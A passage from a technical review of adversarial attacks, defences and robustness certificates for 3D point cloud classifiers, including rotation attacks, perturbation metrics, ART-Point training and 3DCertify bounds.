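| CFG | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| Topo-ADV | 0.0024 | 0.23 | 0.54 |

The two rows probably use different definitions, so Topo-ADV's better values on two measures and worse value on the third may not be comparable. Neither of two readings of L2 fits both rows. If L2 is the norm over the whole cloud, the Chamfer distance as Nampoothiry and colleagues define it can't exceed 2·L2/√N. For CFG with 1,024 points, that limit is 0.014, far below the reported 0.32. If L2 is the average movement per point, Topo-ADV would have had to move its points by 0.54 on average, almost the full budget, with nearly all of them landing next to an original point.

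A comparison with ten other attacks also measures how evenly the points are spread and how much the curvature varies over the object. Against PointNet, Topo-ADV scores 0.012 on evenness and HiT-ADV 0.288, where lower is better. HiT-ADV has the lower curvature score, at 0.47 compared with 1.23 for Topo-ADV. Neither Tang and colleagues nor Nampoothiry and colleagues tested their attack against a defence.

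### Evidence about what people notice

Nampoothiry and colleagues favour the evenness measure because they argue that people are sensitive to irregular density on a surface. That may be true, but they didn't test it with human viewers. Tang and colleagues didn't use human viewers either, and they use "imperceptibility" to mean a set of geometric scores.

*PWAVEP* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the measures more directly by holding the global L2 norm at 2 and varying the pattern of movement. The patterns were defined on a graph joining each point to its nearest neighbours, which move together at low frequencies and in different directions at high ones. Across ten frequency bands, the Chamfer distance stayed almost constant, while the earth mover's distance fell clearly as the frequency rose.

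If 1,024 points all shift by 0.0625 in the same direction, the global norm is 2 and the centre of mass moves by 0.0625, so the earth mover's distance is also 0.0625. If neighbouring points move by the same amount in different directions, the global norm is still 2, but matching some moved points to other points' original positions can reduce the earth mover's distance.

Li and colleagues conclude that high-frequency changes are less noticeable, and their pictures support this to some extent. The low-frequency change visibly bends the object, while the high-frequency one looks like fine surface noise. But the researchers chose these examples, and no viewers judged them. The earth mover's distance also can't be a general measure of visibility, since it is large when the whole object shifts.

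### Adversarial training with an unclear budget

Adversarial training adds attacked clouds, with their correct labels, to a network's training data. To make point cloud classifiers more robust, Jiachen Sun and colleagues (2021) also used self-supervised learning, in which the network learns from tasks that need no human labels. If training under a per-point bound also protected a network against attacks that follow the surface, defenders could train with PGD and ignore the harder measures.

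A result in *3D-ANC* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) seems to rule this out. Under the shape-invariant attack, DGCNN classified 3.7% of objects correctly after adversarial training and 2.5% without any defence. But the training examples came from IFGM, for which the paper lists a limit of 0.5 without naming the norm, while the limit for the shape-invariant attack was 0.08. If both limits apply to single points or coordinates, the training allowed far larger changes than the attack did.

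The trained network also classified only 22.7% of objects correctly under IFGM, the attack used to train it. It had little robustness that could transfer to another attack, so we can learn almost nothing about the two measures from its failure against one.

Jung and colleagues report 81.9% for the same network and attack after training on PGD examples. They don't discuss the discrepancy, but they may have tested the trained networks on clouds generated by attacking the undefended ones. After adversarial training, PointNet scored 85.9% on clean objects and 86.0% under the shifting attack of Xiang and colleagues, which sets no fixed budget. An attacker who computed gradients on the trained network could keep increasing the displacement until the attack worked. Xiang and colleagues found that their clouds rarely fooled a network other than the target.

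Neither experiment therefore shows whether a network that is robust under a per-point bound is also robust to attacks that move points along the surface. A direct test would be to train a network at a stated ε, confirm that it withstands PGD at that ε, and then run the shape-invariant attack on it with displacements of the same size.

### 3D-ANC: spreading the classes apart

Huang and colleagues tried to make the network itself more robust by separating its categories. The last layer of a classifier compares an object's features with one direction per category. Their method, 3D-ANC, makes the angles between these directions equal and as large as possible, about 91.5 degrees for 40 categories. Training pulls each object's features towards its own category's direction and away from that of the most similar wrong category. An outlier filter runs before the network.

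3D-ANC raised DGCNN's average accuracy over five attacks from 27.2% to 80.9%. The gain was smaller for four attacks designed to preserve the shape, from 22.5% to 54.8%. Under the shape-invariant attack alone, 3D-ANC reached 28.4%, below the 41.9% of PointCutMix, which trains on mixtures of two objects.

The results also suggest that some of the attacks were too weak. With 3D-ANC, DGCNN scored 84.3% under IFGM at a limit of 0.5, but 28.4% under the shape-invariant attack at a limit of 0.08. If both limits apply to each point or coordinate, every cloud from the second attack would also satisfy the first limit. True accuracy at 0.5 would then be at most 28.4%, and IFGM would have missed many of the clouds that fool the model.

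Huang and colleagues describe no attack designed around 3D-ANC. They also don't state whether the attacker's gradients took the outlier filter into account.

### PWAVEP and APC: repairing the cloud first

PWAVEP and APC leave the classifier unchanged and try to clean the cloud before it arrives. PWAVEP needs no training. It works as follows:

1. Join each point to its 20 nearest neighbours and use a wavelet transform to separate broad changes in position from fine ones.
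2. Score each point by how strongly its fine-scale components affect the network's loss, and by how unusual its distance to its neighbours is.
3. Delete the top 1% of points. For the next 9%, remove the most influential fine-scale component and rebuild the positions.

The PWAVEP defence raised DGCNN's accuracy under the shape-invariant attack from 0.2% to 74.5%. Outlier removal alone reached 61.8%, and a diffusion-model defence, which gradually removes noise from the cloud, reached 75.7%. PWAVEP lowered accuracy on clean objects by about one percentage point.

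Li and colleagues also measured the Chamfer distance between each repaired cloud and the original. For DGCNN, the attacked clouds had a distance of 0.00152. Outlier removal increased this to 0.00267 but still restored most of the accuracy, while PWAVEP reduced it only slightly, to 0.00143. For PointNet, the diffusion defence and PWAVEP had almost equal distances, 0.00053 and 0.00054, but their accuracies were 51.1% and 75.5%. A cloud's Chamfer distance from the original therefore does not reliably predict whether the network will classify it correctly.

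APC uses a small network that takes in each point, its neighbours and the overall shape, and outputs a displacement meant to cancel the attacker's. Jung and colleagues trained it on pairs of clean and attacked clouds, generating the attacked ones with KNN, HiT-ADV and an attack that deletes points. Outlier removal runs first here too.

With APC, DGCNN's average accuracy over eleven attacks was 83.4%, compared with 69.6% for outlier removal alone. Against PGD, accuracy was 87.1% with or without APC. Against AdvPC, which was not part of its training, APC raised accuracy from 41.2% to 76.7%. Replacing the Chamfer distance with the Hausdorff distance in APC's training changed average accuracy on ModelNet40 by at most 0.2 percentage points.

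The table compares the accuracy of DGCNN on ModelNet40 in the three defence papers.

| Attack and defence | Huang and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Jung and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape-invariant, no defence | 2.5 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Shape-invariant, outlier removal | 6.2 | 61.8 | 74.9 |
| Shape-invariant, new defence | 28.4 | 74.5 | 82.4 |
| HiT-ADV, no defence | 70.1 | 1.3 | 19.7 |
| HiT-ADV, outlier removal | 73.8 | 64.6 | 47.2 |
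| HiT-ADV, new defence | 78.5 | 77.0 | 87.4 |

With the same filter against the same attack, accuracy is 6.2% in one paper and 74.9% in another. Undefended DGCNN withstands HiT-ADV in 70.1% of cases in Huang and colleagues' experiments, but almost never in Li and colleagues'. The papers use different settings, and Huang and colleagues use 2,048 points per cloud while Jung and colleagues use 1,024. The new defences can therefore be compared only with others in the same column.

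Li and colleagues give their attacker full access to the classifier, but they describe no attack on the classifier and PWAVEP together. The attacks in Jung and colleagues' main experiments also target the classifier without APC. An attacker who knew about APC could treat it and the classifier as one network and compute gradients through both. PWAVEP is harder to attack this way because it deletes points, but an attacker could work out which points it will delete, keep that choice fixed for one gradient step, and then repeat.

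## Rotations and other transformations that move all points together

The attacks described so far give every point its own displacement. In a transformation threat model, the attacker chooses only the few parameters of a formula that moves the whole cloud. A rotation takes three angles, whereas separate displacements for 1,024 points take 3,072 numbers. The threat model sets a range for each parameter, such as −5° to 5° for an angle, instead of ε.

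### Rotation, shear, taper and twist

Lorenz and colleagues write the transformed cloud as f(P, θ), where P is the original cloud and θ is the list of parameters. A network is robust on P if it gives the same answer for every θ in the allowed range. With z as the vertical axis, their formulas send a point (x, y, z) to these positions:

- Rotation about the z axis: (x·cos θ − y·sin θ, x·sin θ + y·cos θ, z).
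- Shear: (x + θ₁z, y + θ₂z, z). Horizontal slices slide sideways in proportion to their height, as when someone pushes over a stack of cards.
- Taper: (c·x, c·y, z), with c = 1 + (½θ₁² + θ₂)·z. One end of the object gets wider and the other gets narrower.
- Twist: the rotation formula with θz in place of θ, so each slice turns by an angle proportional to its height.

Taper has two parameters, but they enter only through the sum ½θ₁² + θ₂, so the attacker effectively controls one number. The table shows what each transformation does to the point (0.6, 0, 0.8), which lies on the unit sphere.

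| Transformation | Parameters | New position | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | θ = 10° | (0.591, 0.104, 0.8) | 0.105 |
| Shear | θ₁ = 0.1, θ₂ = 0 | (0.680, 0, 0.8) | 0.080 |
| Taper | θ₁ = 0, θ₂ = 0.1 | (0.648, 0, 0.8) | 0.048 |
| Twist | θ = 10° per unit of height | (0.594, 0.084, 0.8) | 0.084 |

A point at the same horizontal position but at height −0.8 moves as far in each case. Rotation moves it in the same direction as the upper point, while shear, taper and twist move it in the opposite direction. These three therefore change the distances between points, and so change the shape. Rotation is an isometry, meaning that it preserves all distances.

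To rotate an object about all three axes, the attacker turns it about one axis after another. The order matters, so the same three angle ranges can give slightly different sets of rotations in different papers. Shifting the whole cloud is also an isometry, but neither Lorenz and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues test it. The usual preprocessing centres every cloud, which cancels any shift.

### From an angle to a distance

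Suppose a point lies at distance r from the axis and the object turns by an angle θ. The point's old position, its new position and the nearest place on the axis form a triangle with two sides of length r and the angle θ between them. Halving this angle splits the triangle into two right-angled triangles, and in each of them the side opposite the half-angle has length r·sin(θ/2). The point has therefore moved

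2r·sin(θ/2).

For small angles this is close to r times the angle in radians. The table gives the distance for a point at the edge of the unit sphere and for one halfway out.

| Angle | Moved at r = 1 | Moved at r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.57° | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 2.87° | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| 10° | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| 60° | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 90° | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| 180° | 2.0 | 1.0 |

A similarly small rotation uses up a global L2 budget. For random points on the unit sphere, the squared distance from the axis averages 2/3, so rotating 1,024 of them by an angle θ gives a global L2 norm of about 52·sin(θ/2). A 2.2° rotation gives a norm of about 1, the budget Liu and colleagues set for several of their attacks.

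### Why neither threat model contains the other

The two threat models overlap only for very small rotations. No point of a normalised cloud is farther than 1 from an axis through the centre, so a rotation of up to 2·arcsin(ε/2) moves every point by at most ε. A network that is robust to all per-point movements of up to ε is therefore robust to all these rotations. At ε = 0.01, the limit is 0.57° in either direction.

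Larger rotations exceed the per-point bound. Raising ε to include them doesn't help, because at ε = 1.0, which is enough for a 60° turn, the attacker could replace the chair with almost anything else.

Conversely, robustness to rotation does not protect a network against movements of individual points. Rotations preserve the distances between points, but an attacker who lifts one point of a tabletop by 0.01 changes the distances from that point to its neighbours. A network that gives the same answer under every rotation could therefore still change its answer when one point is lifted.

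### Turning a symmetric object

The Hausdorff distance never exceeds the largest displacement, but for a rotation it can be far smaller. Take 100 evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1. Rotating the circle by 180° about its center moves every point by 2, but each point lands exactly where another used to be, so the Hausdorff distance is 0. At 181.8° every point lands midway between two old positions, and the distance is 0.031, the largest value for any angle.

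A chair behaves differently. If the top of its back is 0.8 above the seat, half a turn moves the top to 0.8 above the seat's front edge, where the original chair had no points. The Hausdorff distance is then about 0.8.

A large rotation keeps the Hausdorff distance small only if the object is symmetric under that rotation. When a sphere of randomly sampled points is rotated by a large angle, the Hausdorff distance is about 0.17, similar to the distance between two independent samples of the sphere. A network with max pooling is continuous in this distance, so turning a plate about its own axis should hardly change the network's output. Tipping the plate onto its edge gives a large Hausdorff distance, even though the object is still a plate.

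### Searching for a rotation that fools the network

Zhao and colleagues call their black-box search the Thompson sampling isometry attack, or TSI. Thompson sampling is a method for choosing repeatedly among options with unknown success rates, and it tries the promising ones more often as evidence builds up. The attack works as follows:

1. Divide the range of each of the three angles into four equal parts, which gives 64 boxes of angles. For each box, keep a count of successes and a count of failures, both starting at 1.
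2. For each box, draw a plausible success rate from the beta distribution with these counts. A box with few tries can draw almost any value, while one with many tries draws a value near its actual record.
3. Pick the box with the highest draw, choose random angles inside it, and turn the object.
4. If the network gets the turned object wrong, add a success to that box, and otherwise a failure. Stop after a success or when the tries run out.

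The counts carry over from one object to the next, so the search gradually learns which angles this network handles badly.

Zhao and colleagues attacked PointNet, PointNet++, DGCNN and RS-CNN, which computes features from the geometric relations between neighbouring points. They had trained all four networks with random rotations about the vertical axis only. The attack could rotate the clouds by any angle. They tested it on 2,000 ModelNet40 clouds of 2,048 points each, excluding objects that the network already misclassified. The table gives the success rates in per cent.

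| Network | 1 try | 2 tries | 10 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 92.7 | 96.9 | 98.3 |
| PointNet++ | 83.7 | 91.3 | 95.7 |
| DGCNN | 79.6 | 89.8 | 97.3 |
| RS-CNN | 85.7 | 94.2 | 96.8 |

A single try usually works, so the search is hardly necessary. With all angles allowed, most rotations leave the object on its side or upside down, and the training data contained no such poses. These rates mainly measure how strongly the networks rely on objects being upright.

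### Adding a stretch

Their white-box attack, combined targeted restricted isometry (CTRI), starts from a rotation and then lets the transformation depart from it. A 3 × 3 matrix A moves every point x to Ax. If A is a rotation or reflection, AᵀA equals the identity matrix I. To measure how far another matrix is from this ideal, Zhao and colleagues use a spectral penalty, the largest singular value of AᵀA − I:

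σ(AᵀA − I) = max over x ≠ 0 of | |Ax|²/|x|² − 1 |.

The penalty is the largest relative change in squared length in any direction. A matrix that stretches one axis by 10% and leaves the other two unchanged has a penalty of 1.1² − 1, or 0.21.

The attack has three steps:

1. Run TSI. If it finds a rotation that fools the network, stop. If not, keep the rotation that gave the correct category its lowest score.
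2. Adjust all nine entries of the matrix by gradient descent, to reduce σ(AᵀA − I) + λ·g. The term g is the amount by which the best other score exceeds that of the target category, or zero if the target leads. The target is the network's second choice, and λ is 0.001.
3. Stop at the first error or after a fixed number of gradient steps.

With all angles allowed, 50 tries for TSI and up to 1,000 gradient steps, the success rate was between 98.9% and 100% on the four networks. The stretching contributed little here because TSI had already fooled the network for nearly every object. The average penalty was at most 0.004.

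Zhao and colleagues also report that clouds made by CTRI transfer well, with those made for one network fooling another in 80.6% to 95.8% of cases. By comparison, clouds that Xiang and colleagues made for PointNet by shifting points fooled DGCNN in only 1.9% of cases. But a single TSI try against the new network does nearly as well as transferring CTRI clouds. DGCNN, for example, misclassified between 80.6% and 85.7% of the transferred clouds and 79.6% of those from one TSI try. The transfer rates seem to be high because all four networks tend to misclassify objects in unfamiliar poses, whichever network the attacker used to find the pose.

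### What happened within 2.81 degrees

Zhao and colleagues tested how small a rotation could still fool PointNet by narrowing the range of each angle and repeating the attack with up to 100 tries and 1,000 gradient steps.

| Range for each axis | Rotation alone (TSI), % | Rotation and stretching (CTRI), % | Mean penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±90° | 99.3 | 100.0 | 0.001 |
| ±45° | 99.4 | 99.9 | 0.001 |
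| ±22.5° | 98.2 | 99.9 | 0.003 |
| ±11.25° | 69.5 | 99.8 | 0.037 |
| ±5.63° | 18.0 | 98.2 | 0.178 |
| ±2.81° | 5.5 | 95.5 | 0.287 |

Rotation alone becomes much weaker below about 20°, but CTRI keeps working because it stretches the object more and more. A penalty of 0.287 allows a length to grow by 13% (a factor of √1.287) or shrink by 16% (a factor of √0.713). A shear of 0.25, which makes a vertical chair leg lean by 14°, has about the same penalty.

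The average penalty also includes zeros for objects that needed no stretching. Among the objects that did, the average was 0.356, enough to make an object 16% longer or 20% shorter in one direction. The 5.5% of rotations that succeeded are too few to explain the gap between the two averages, so objects that PointNet misclassified before any attack may also have counted as zeros. The largest penalty was 2.605, which means at least one object became nearly twice as long in some direction.

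Even the angle can exceed 2.81°, because the range limits only the starting rotation and the gradient steps can then turn the object further. The penalty does not discourage this, because applying any rotation after A leaves AᵀA unchanged.

The paper's abstract nevertheless gives the success rate as over 95% "even within an imperceptible rotation range", in a sentence that does not mention the stretching. Lorenz and colleagues cite the 95% as the success rate of 3D rotations and infer that nobody could prove the same network robust beyond such small angles. This inference fails because the success rate for rotations is 5.5%.

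The TSI column gives an upper limit on what a proof could achieve for this PointNet, because no valid proof can cover an object on which the attack has already fooled the network. Among objects that the network classifies correctly, a proof could cover at most 94.5% at ±2.81°, 82.0% at ±5.63° and 30.5% at ±11.25°. The true limits may be lower, since 100 random tries can miss a rotation that fools the network.

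The 5.5% is also far lower than the result for a per-point attack with displacements of a similar size. With all three angles at 2.81°, the total turn is about 4.9°, which moves a point at r = 1 by up to 0.086. When Liu and colleagues let every point move separately by up to 0.05, they fooled PointNet in 88.1% of cases. The two experiments differ in training, number of points and access to gradients, but the gap is so large that the main reason is probably that a rotation attacker can choose only three angles, while a per-point attacker can choose how each point moves.

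### Undoing the symmetry before measuring

Under the distances in the earlier sections, a rotated chair differs from the original. Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann (2023), in *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks*, look for a distance that treats the two as the same. They start from an ordinary distance d and a group G of symmetries of the task. A group is a set of transformations in which any two can be combined and each can be undone, such as all rotations or all reorderings of the rows. For classification, a symmetry of the task leaves the correct label unchanged.

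They set three requirements for the new distance D:

1. Applying a symmetry to the altered cloud must not change its distance from the original, so D(x, g·x′) = D(x, x′) for every g in G.
2. Clouds that were close must stay close, so D(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x′).
3. D must be the largest distance that meets the other two requirements. Without this condition, a distance of zero between all clouds would qualify.

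Exactly one distance meets all three:

D(x, x′) = min over g in G of d(x, g·x′).

What Schuchardt and colleagues call the action-induced distance is the distance that remains between the altered cloud and the original once they are aligned as closely as the symmetries allow. A plainer name for it is aligned distance.

Any distance that meets requirements 1 and 2 has the same value from x to x′ as from x to g·x′, and this value is at most d(x, g·x′). This holds for every g, so the value is at most the minimum of d(x, g·x′) over all g. The formula is right because this minimum also meets both requirements, which makes it the largest distance that does.

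A cloud has two points, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.5, 0), and d is the largest distance that any point moves. An attacker turns the cloud by 90° about the z axis, which gives (0, 1, 0) and (−0.5, 0, 0), and nudges the first point to (0.03, 1, 0). Compared row by row, the two clouds have d = 1.39, the distance the first point moved. Turning the cloud back by 90° leaves the first point displaced by 0.03 and returns the second to its original position. Turning it back by about 88.9° instead leaves each point displaced by 0.01, so the aligned distance under rotation is 0.01. This is smaller than the nudge because a small rotation accounts for part of the nudge.

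The choice of d and G produces several familiar distances.

| Ordinary distance d | Symmetries G | Aligned distance |
|---|---|---|
| Any | None | d itself |
| Largest displacement of a point | Reordering the rows | Bottleneck distance |
| Hausdorff | Reordering the rows | Hausdorff, unchanged |
| Global L2 | Reordering, rotation and translation | Registration distance |

The aligned distance is usually hard to compute because it requires searching over all row orders and rotations at once. In the corresponding threat model, an attacker adds noise of size at most ε to x and then applies any symmetry. Because every symmetry can be undone, the attacker can produce exactly the clouds within aligned distance ε of x.

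When ε = 0, the combined threat model allows only the symmetries in G. If G contains all rotations, this is the threat model of TSI at full range. Ten tries of TSI made PointNet misclassify 98.3% of the objects it had originally classified correctly, so at most 1.7% of those it had classified correctly could be robust under the combined threat model, even without noise.

The aligned distance also differs between the two attacks by Zhao and colleagues. A cloud made by rotation alone is at distance 0 from the original. If CTRI uses a matrix with a penalty of 0.287, undoing its rotation still leaves a stretch, which can move a point at the edge of the sphere by up to 0.16, about three times a per-point budget of 0.05.

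A limited range of angles does not fit this definition directly, because it isn't a group. Two turns of 5° make a turn of 10°, which lies outside a range of ±5°. Schuchardt and colleagues treat such cases as a weaker version of their threat model, in which the attacker may use only some of the symmetries.

In some tasks, the correct output transforms with the input. When a molecule rotates, the forces on its atoms rotate with it, so a network that predicts the same force vectors as before is wrong. Schuchardt and colleagues therefore undo the symmetry transformation on the output before comparing it with the original prediction. If the network has all the symmetries of the task, the comparison does not depend on which transformation the attacker chose, so robustness to noise alone is enough. The proofs by symmetry-preserving smoothing in the next section rely on this equivalence.

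### Why the cube causes trouble again

The definition is simplest when the symmetries preserve the distance d. Rotations preserve both the per-point Euclidean bound and the global L2 norm, so under either one it makes no difference whether the attacker adds the noise before or after rotating the object.

The cube depends on the choice of axes, so the order of the rotation and the noise matters. Suppose ε is 0.05 and the attacker rotates the object by 45° about the z axis. If the attacker adds the noise after the rotation, each point lies in a cube aligned with the axes, and no coordinate is more than 0.05 from the cube's centre. If the attacker adds the noise first, the cube rotates with the object, and its edges reach 0.071 from the centre along the x and y axes.

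Schuchardt and colleagues consider a variant for such cases that allows a symmetry on both the original and the altered cloud. This variant can make the distance smaller than necessary, which violates the third requirement. A claim based on it would cover predictions for the original object in every pose, not just the one prediction in question. They expect the problem to be rare in practice, since the usual symmetries preserve the usual Euclidean distances. But the l∞ bound is common in work on point clouds, so anyone who combines it with rotations has to state which comes first, or avoid the issue by using the ball instead.

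### Six, nine and the choice of symmetries

Ignoring rotation is a mistake if the correct answer depends on orientation. Schuchardt and colleagues give the example of handwritten digits, where half a turn changes a 6 into a 9. A distance that ignores rotation would be suitable for outlining cell nuclei in a microscope image, but it would treat a 6 and a 9 as the same input. Their definition therefore takes the symmetries from the task rather than from the network, and researchers have to identify those symmetries themselves.

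For 3D objects, too, the object and the task determine whether a transformation preserves the correct label. Zhao and colleagues count reflections as isometries and report that attacks with reflections work better than rotations in some settings. Mirroring a chair does not change its label, but mirroring a left shoe turns it into a right shoe. A traffic cone that has fallen over is still a cone, but a system that checks whether it is standing should give a different answer. Restricting the angle helps with rotations. For example, turning a 6 by 20° does not make it a 9, although turning it by 180° does.

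Other harmless changes aren't symmetries in this sense. Rolling up a sheet of paper preserves distances measured along the paper but changes straight-line distances. For example, bending a strip of length 2 into a half circle leaves its ends about 1.27 apart. This kind of change is called an isometric deformation, and bending an arm is a rough example. No rotation can undo it, so the aligned distance under rotation remains large. Adding such bends to G would be difficult because the possible bends depend on the object, while a group has to apply to every cloud in the same way.

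### Training on rotated objects

As a defense, Zhao and colleagues trained PointNet with a random 3D rotation applied to each object with probability p. At p = 1, mean accuracy fell to 69.5%. With p between 0.1 and 0.3, accuracy stayed around 90%, but TSI still succeeded in roughly 80% of cases. CTRI remained highly successful throughout.

Wang, Yang and Tao (2022), in *ART-Point*, train on the rotations that harm the network most. To find them, they use the gradient of the loss J with respect to an angle. A small turn about the z axis moves a point at (x, y, z) in the direction (−y, x, 0), so the loss changes at the rate

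∂J/∂θ = sum over i of ( x_i · ∂J/∂y_i − y_i · ∂J/∂x_i ).

This sum helps to explain why small rotations are weak attacks. Under a per-point bound, each point moves in the direction that raises the loss, so every contribution is positive. A rotation moves some points in directions that raise the loss and others in directions that lower it, so their contributions partly cancel.

The attack starts from a random pose and takes ten steps. At each step it computes this rate for all three axes, picks the axis whose rate has the largest absolute value, and turns the object by a fixed angle in the direction that raises the loss. Wang and colleagues optimise angles instead of matrix entries so that the result is always a pure rotation. They point out that CTRI deforms the object, although they list it among rotation attacks.

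Their attack fooled PointNet in 99.5% of cases, PointNet++ in 99.0% and DGCNN in 98.5%. They report that this beats TSI and CTRI on all three networks. However, their figures for these two older attacks are identical to the ones Zhao and colleagues reported when TSI had only two tries and CTRI only seven gradient steps. With 1,000 steps, CTRI had reached 100% on PointNet and 99.5% on DGCNN.

Training only on each object's own worst rotation led to overfitting. Wang and colleagues noticed that a rotation that fools the network on one bench usually also fools it on other benches, so they store the angles in a pool for each category and draw from it during training. They fill the pool by attacking three networks, then retrain the target network once. For PointNet, this gave 84.3% accuracy on randomly rotated objects, compared with 82.9% for a pool built from PointNet alone and 74.4% for training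 on random rotations.

The table compares accuracy on ModelNet40 for networks trained on random rotations, networks trained with ART-Point, and networks with built-in robustness to rotation.

| Network | Upright objects | Random rotation | Rotation attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet, random rotations | 76.7 | 74.4 | 55.6 |
| PointNet++, random rotations | 82.3 | 80.1 | 58.9 |
| DGCNN, random rotations | 87.6 | 85.7 | 65.6 |
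| PointNet, ART-Point | 85.5 | 84.3 | 85.6 |
| PointNet++, ART-Point | 88.6 | 87.5 | 90.1 |
| DGCNN, ART-Point | 91.3 | 90.5 | 91.5 |
| VN-DGCNN | 90.2 | 90.2 | 90.2 |
| SFCNN | 90.1 | 90.1 | 90.1 |
| RI-Framework | 89.4 | 89.3 | 89.4 |
| VN-PointNet | 77.2 | 77.2 | 77.2 |

Models trained with random rotations are about 20 percentage points less accurate under adversarial rotation than under random rotation, so an attacker can evidently still find rotations that they misclassify. ART-Point also does better on upright objects.

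ART-Point's results under attack are harder to believe. All three networks score higher under attack than on randomly rotated objects, and slightly higher than on upright ones, although a search for the worst rotation should not improve accuracy. In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues report that their attack succeeds against the retrained networks in 12.8%, 7.9% and 6.6% of cases. If those are shares of the objects that each network classifies correctly when upright, accuracy under attack would be about 75% for PointNet, 82% for PointNet++ and 85% for DGCNN. The higher scores may come from rotations computed for other networks. If the lower figures are right, ART-Point is still a large improvement over random rotations, but SFCNN and VN-DGCNN would withstand the attack better than all three retrained networks.

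### Networks that ignore the pose

The last four networks in the table have nearly the same accuracy in every column because their design removes the influence of the pose. Researchers have found several ways to do this.

Some networks, including RI-Framework and the more recent RIConv++, replace the coordinates with quantities that rotation does not change, such as distances between neighbouring points and angles between the lines that join them. RIConv++ describes each neighbour of a point by one distance and seven angles.

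Equivariant networks keep directional information, and every internal feature rotates with the object. In the vector neuron networks VN-PointNet and VN-DGCNN, each feature is a 3D vector instead of a single number. The final layers compute the category from quantities that don't depend on the pose.

Another approach rotates each object into a standard pose before classifying it, usually by finding the directions in which its points spread the most. These directions are lines without a preferred end, so several poses remain possible and the network has to choose among them or combine them. Small displacements within a per-point bound can also disrupt this method. The points of a round table spread equally in every horizontal direction, so moving them slightly can rotate the computed axes by a large angle. An attacker who can't gain anything by rotating the object might therefore still use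 small displacements to make the preprocessing rotate it. PointNet's T-net is also meant to bring objects into a standard pose, but it has to learn how, and the results of Zhao and colleagues suggest that it doesn't learn this for unfamiliar rotations.

If a network is exactly invariant to rotation, an attacker who can only rotate the object can't change the output. Invariance doesn't guarantee accuracy, however, and VN-PointNet's is 77.2%. Wang and colleagues argue that networks of this kind give up useful information, because the pose of an upright object helps to identify it. Rotation invariance also doesn't address the noise in the combined threat model, and the comparison by Wang and colleagues includes no attack that moves points individually.

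Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) address both problems in *Rotation Perturbation Robustness in Point Cloud Analysis*. They focus on small, accidental rotations, which can come from a shifted sensor, an unstable system or measurement errors. They argue that networks built on invariant features often perform poorly on data with noise and outliers, and that converting the coordinates slows these networks down.

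Their method trains two networks together, with RIConv++ as the teacher and a student that works on the original coordinates. Training moves the student's features closer to the teacher's, which do not depend on the pose. Because the two networks have very different architectures, matching the features directly would distort them, so the method aligns only the features' local structure. After training, Xu and colleagues discard the teacher, and the student runs without converting coordinates.

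Under random rotations, they report average accuracy gains of 4.92% on ModelNet40 and 4.41% on ScanObjectNN over popular rotation-robust networks. They also report good resistance to noise and outliers. Random rotations are a milder test than searching for the worst rotation, as the 20-point gap in Wang and colleagues' results shows. The student also has no built-in invariance, so an attacker with access to its gradients may find rotations that random testing misses.

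## What has been proved under each threat model

A failed attack may have missed an input that would have worked. A certificate proves that no input allowed by the threat model changes the prediction, so a better attack can't overturn it. Researchers have certified point cloud classifiers mainly by calculating bounds on the network's possible outputs, or by classifying many randomly altered copies of the cloud and taking a vote.

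### Enclosing every allowed input

In principle, a program could work out exactly which outputs a network can produce from all the allowed inputs, but this is feasible only for small networks. In their verifier, 3DCertify, Lorenz and colleagues instead use relaxation, which has three steps:

1. Enclose all the allowed inputs in a simple convex shape. The shape may include other clouds, but it must not leave out any allowed one.
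2. Push the shape through the network layer by layer, enlarging it where necessary so that it stays simple and still contains every possible output.
3. Check the final shape. If the correct category has the highest score everywhere in it, the network is robust on this object.

A proof found this way is always valid, but a failed attempt doesn't show that the network is vulnerable, because the wrong answer may occur only in a part of the shape that no allowed input can reach.

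The simplest shape is a box, which gives each number its own range but doesn't capture how the numbers are related. Suppose two points lie at (1, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, 0), and the object turns by up to 1° in either direction about the z axis. Their y coordinates change by up to 0.017 in opposite directions, so their sum is always 0. A box also includes cases where both coordinates rise or fall together, so it allows sums from −0.035 to 0.035. Ranges can widen in this way wherever a layer adds related numbers.

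### A straight-line bound on a rotation

3DCertify preserves part of this relation by bounding each coordinate between two straight-line functions of the angle. A rotation by θ about the z axis changes a point's x coordinate to x·cos θ − y·sin θ. The first-order Taylor approximation around θ = 0 replaces this with x − yθ, and the error is

½ · (−x·cos ξ + y·sin ξ) · θ²

for some angle ξ between 0 and θ.

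Lorenz and colleagues work this out for the point (1, 1, 1) and angles from −90° to 90°, or −π/2 to π/2 in radians. In this range, cos ξ lies between 0 and 1 and sin ξ between −1 and 1, so the bracket lies between −2 and 1. Since θ² is at most π²/4, the error lies between −π²/4 and π²/8, and the new coordinate x′ satisfies

1 − θ − 2.47 ≤ x′ ≤ 1 − θ + 1.23.

The error in the y coordinate has the same limits. These bounds are valid but far too wide to be useful, since the upper and lower bounds are 3.7 apart at every angle.

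Splitting the range of angles into pieces solves this problem. The program proves robustness on each piece separately, with an approximation around its middle. The error grows with the square of the angle, so its bounds are 8,100 times narrower for a 2° piece than for a 180° one. For a 2° piece, the error at the point (1, 1, 1) is at most about 0.0003. Lorenz and colleagues used 2° pieces, so they needed 60 for ±60° about one axis and 125 for ±5° about three axes. A range of ±60° about three axes would need 216,000.

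The table gives the percentage of correctly classified objects certified using the paper's bounds, boxes around the rotated points, and an earlier method that finds linear bounds by sampling and optimisation.

| Bounds on the rotated points | One axis, ±20° | One axis, ±60° | Two axes, ±5° | Two axes, ±10° | Three axes, ±2° | Three axes, ±5° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 70.7 | 54.3 | 6.5 | 3.3 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
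| Boxes, refined by further splitting | 84.8 | 80.4 | 10.9 | 4.3 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Straight lines, Taylor | 96.7 | 95.7 | 89.1 | 73.9 | 69.6 | 58.7 |
| Straight lines, optimised | 96.7 | 95.7 | 89.1 | 73.9 | 72.8 | 58.7 |

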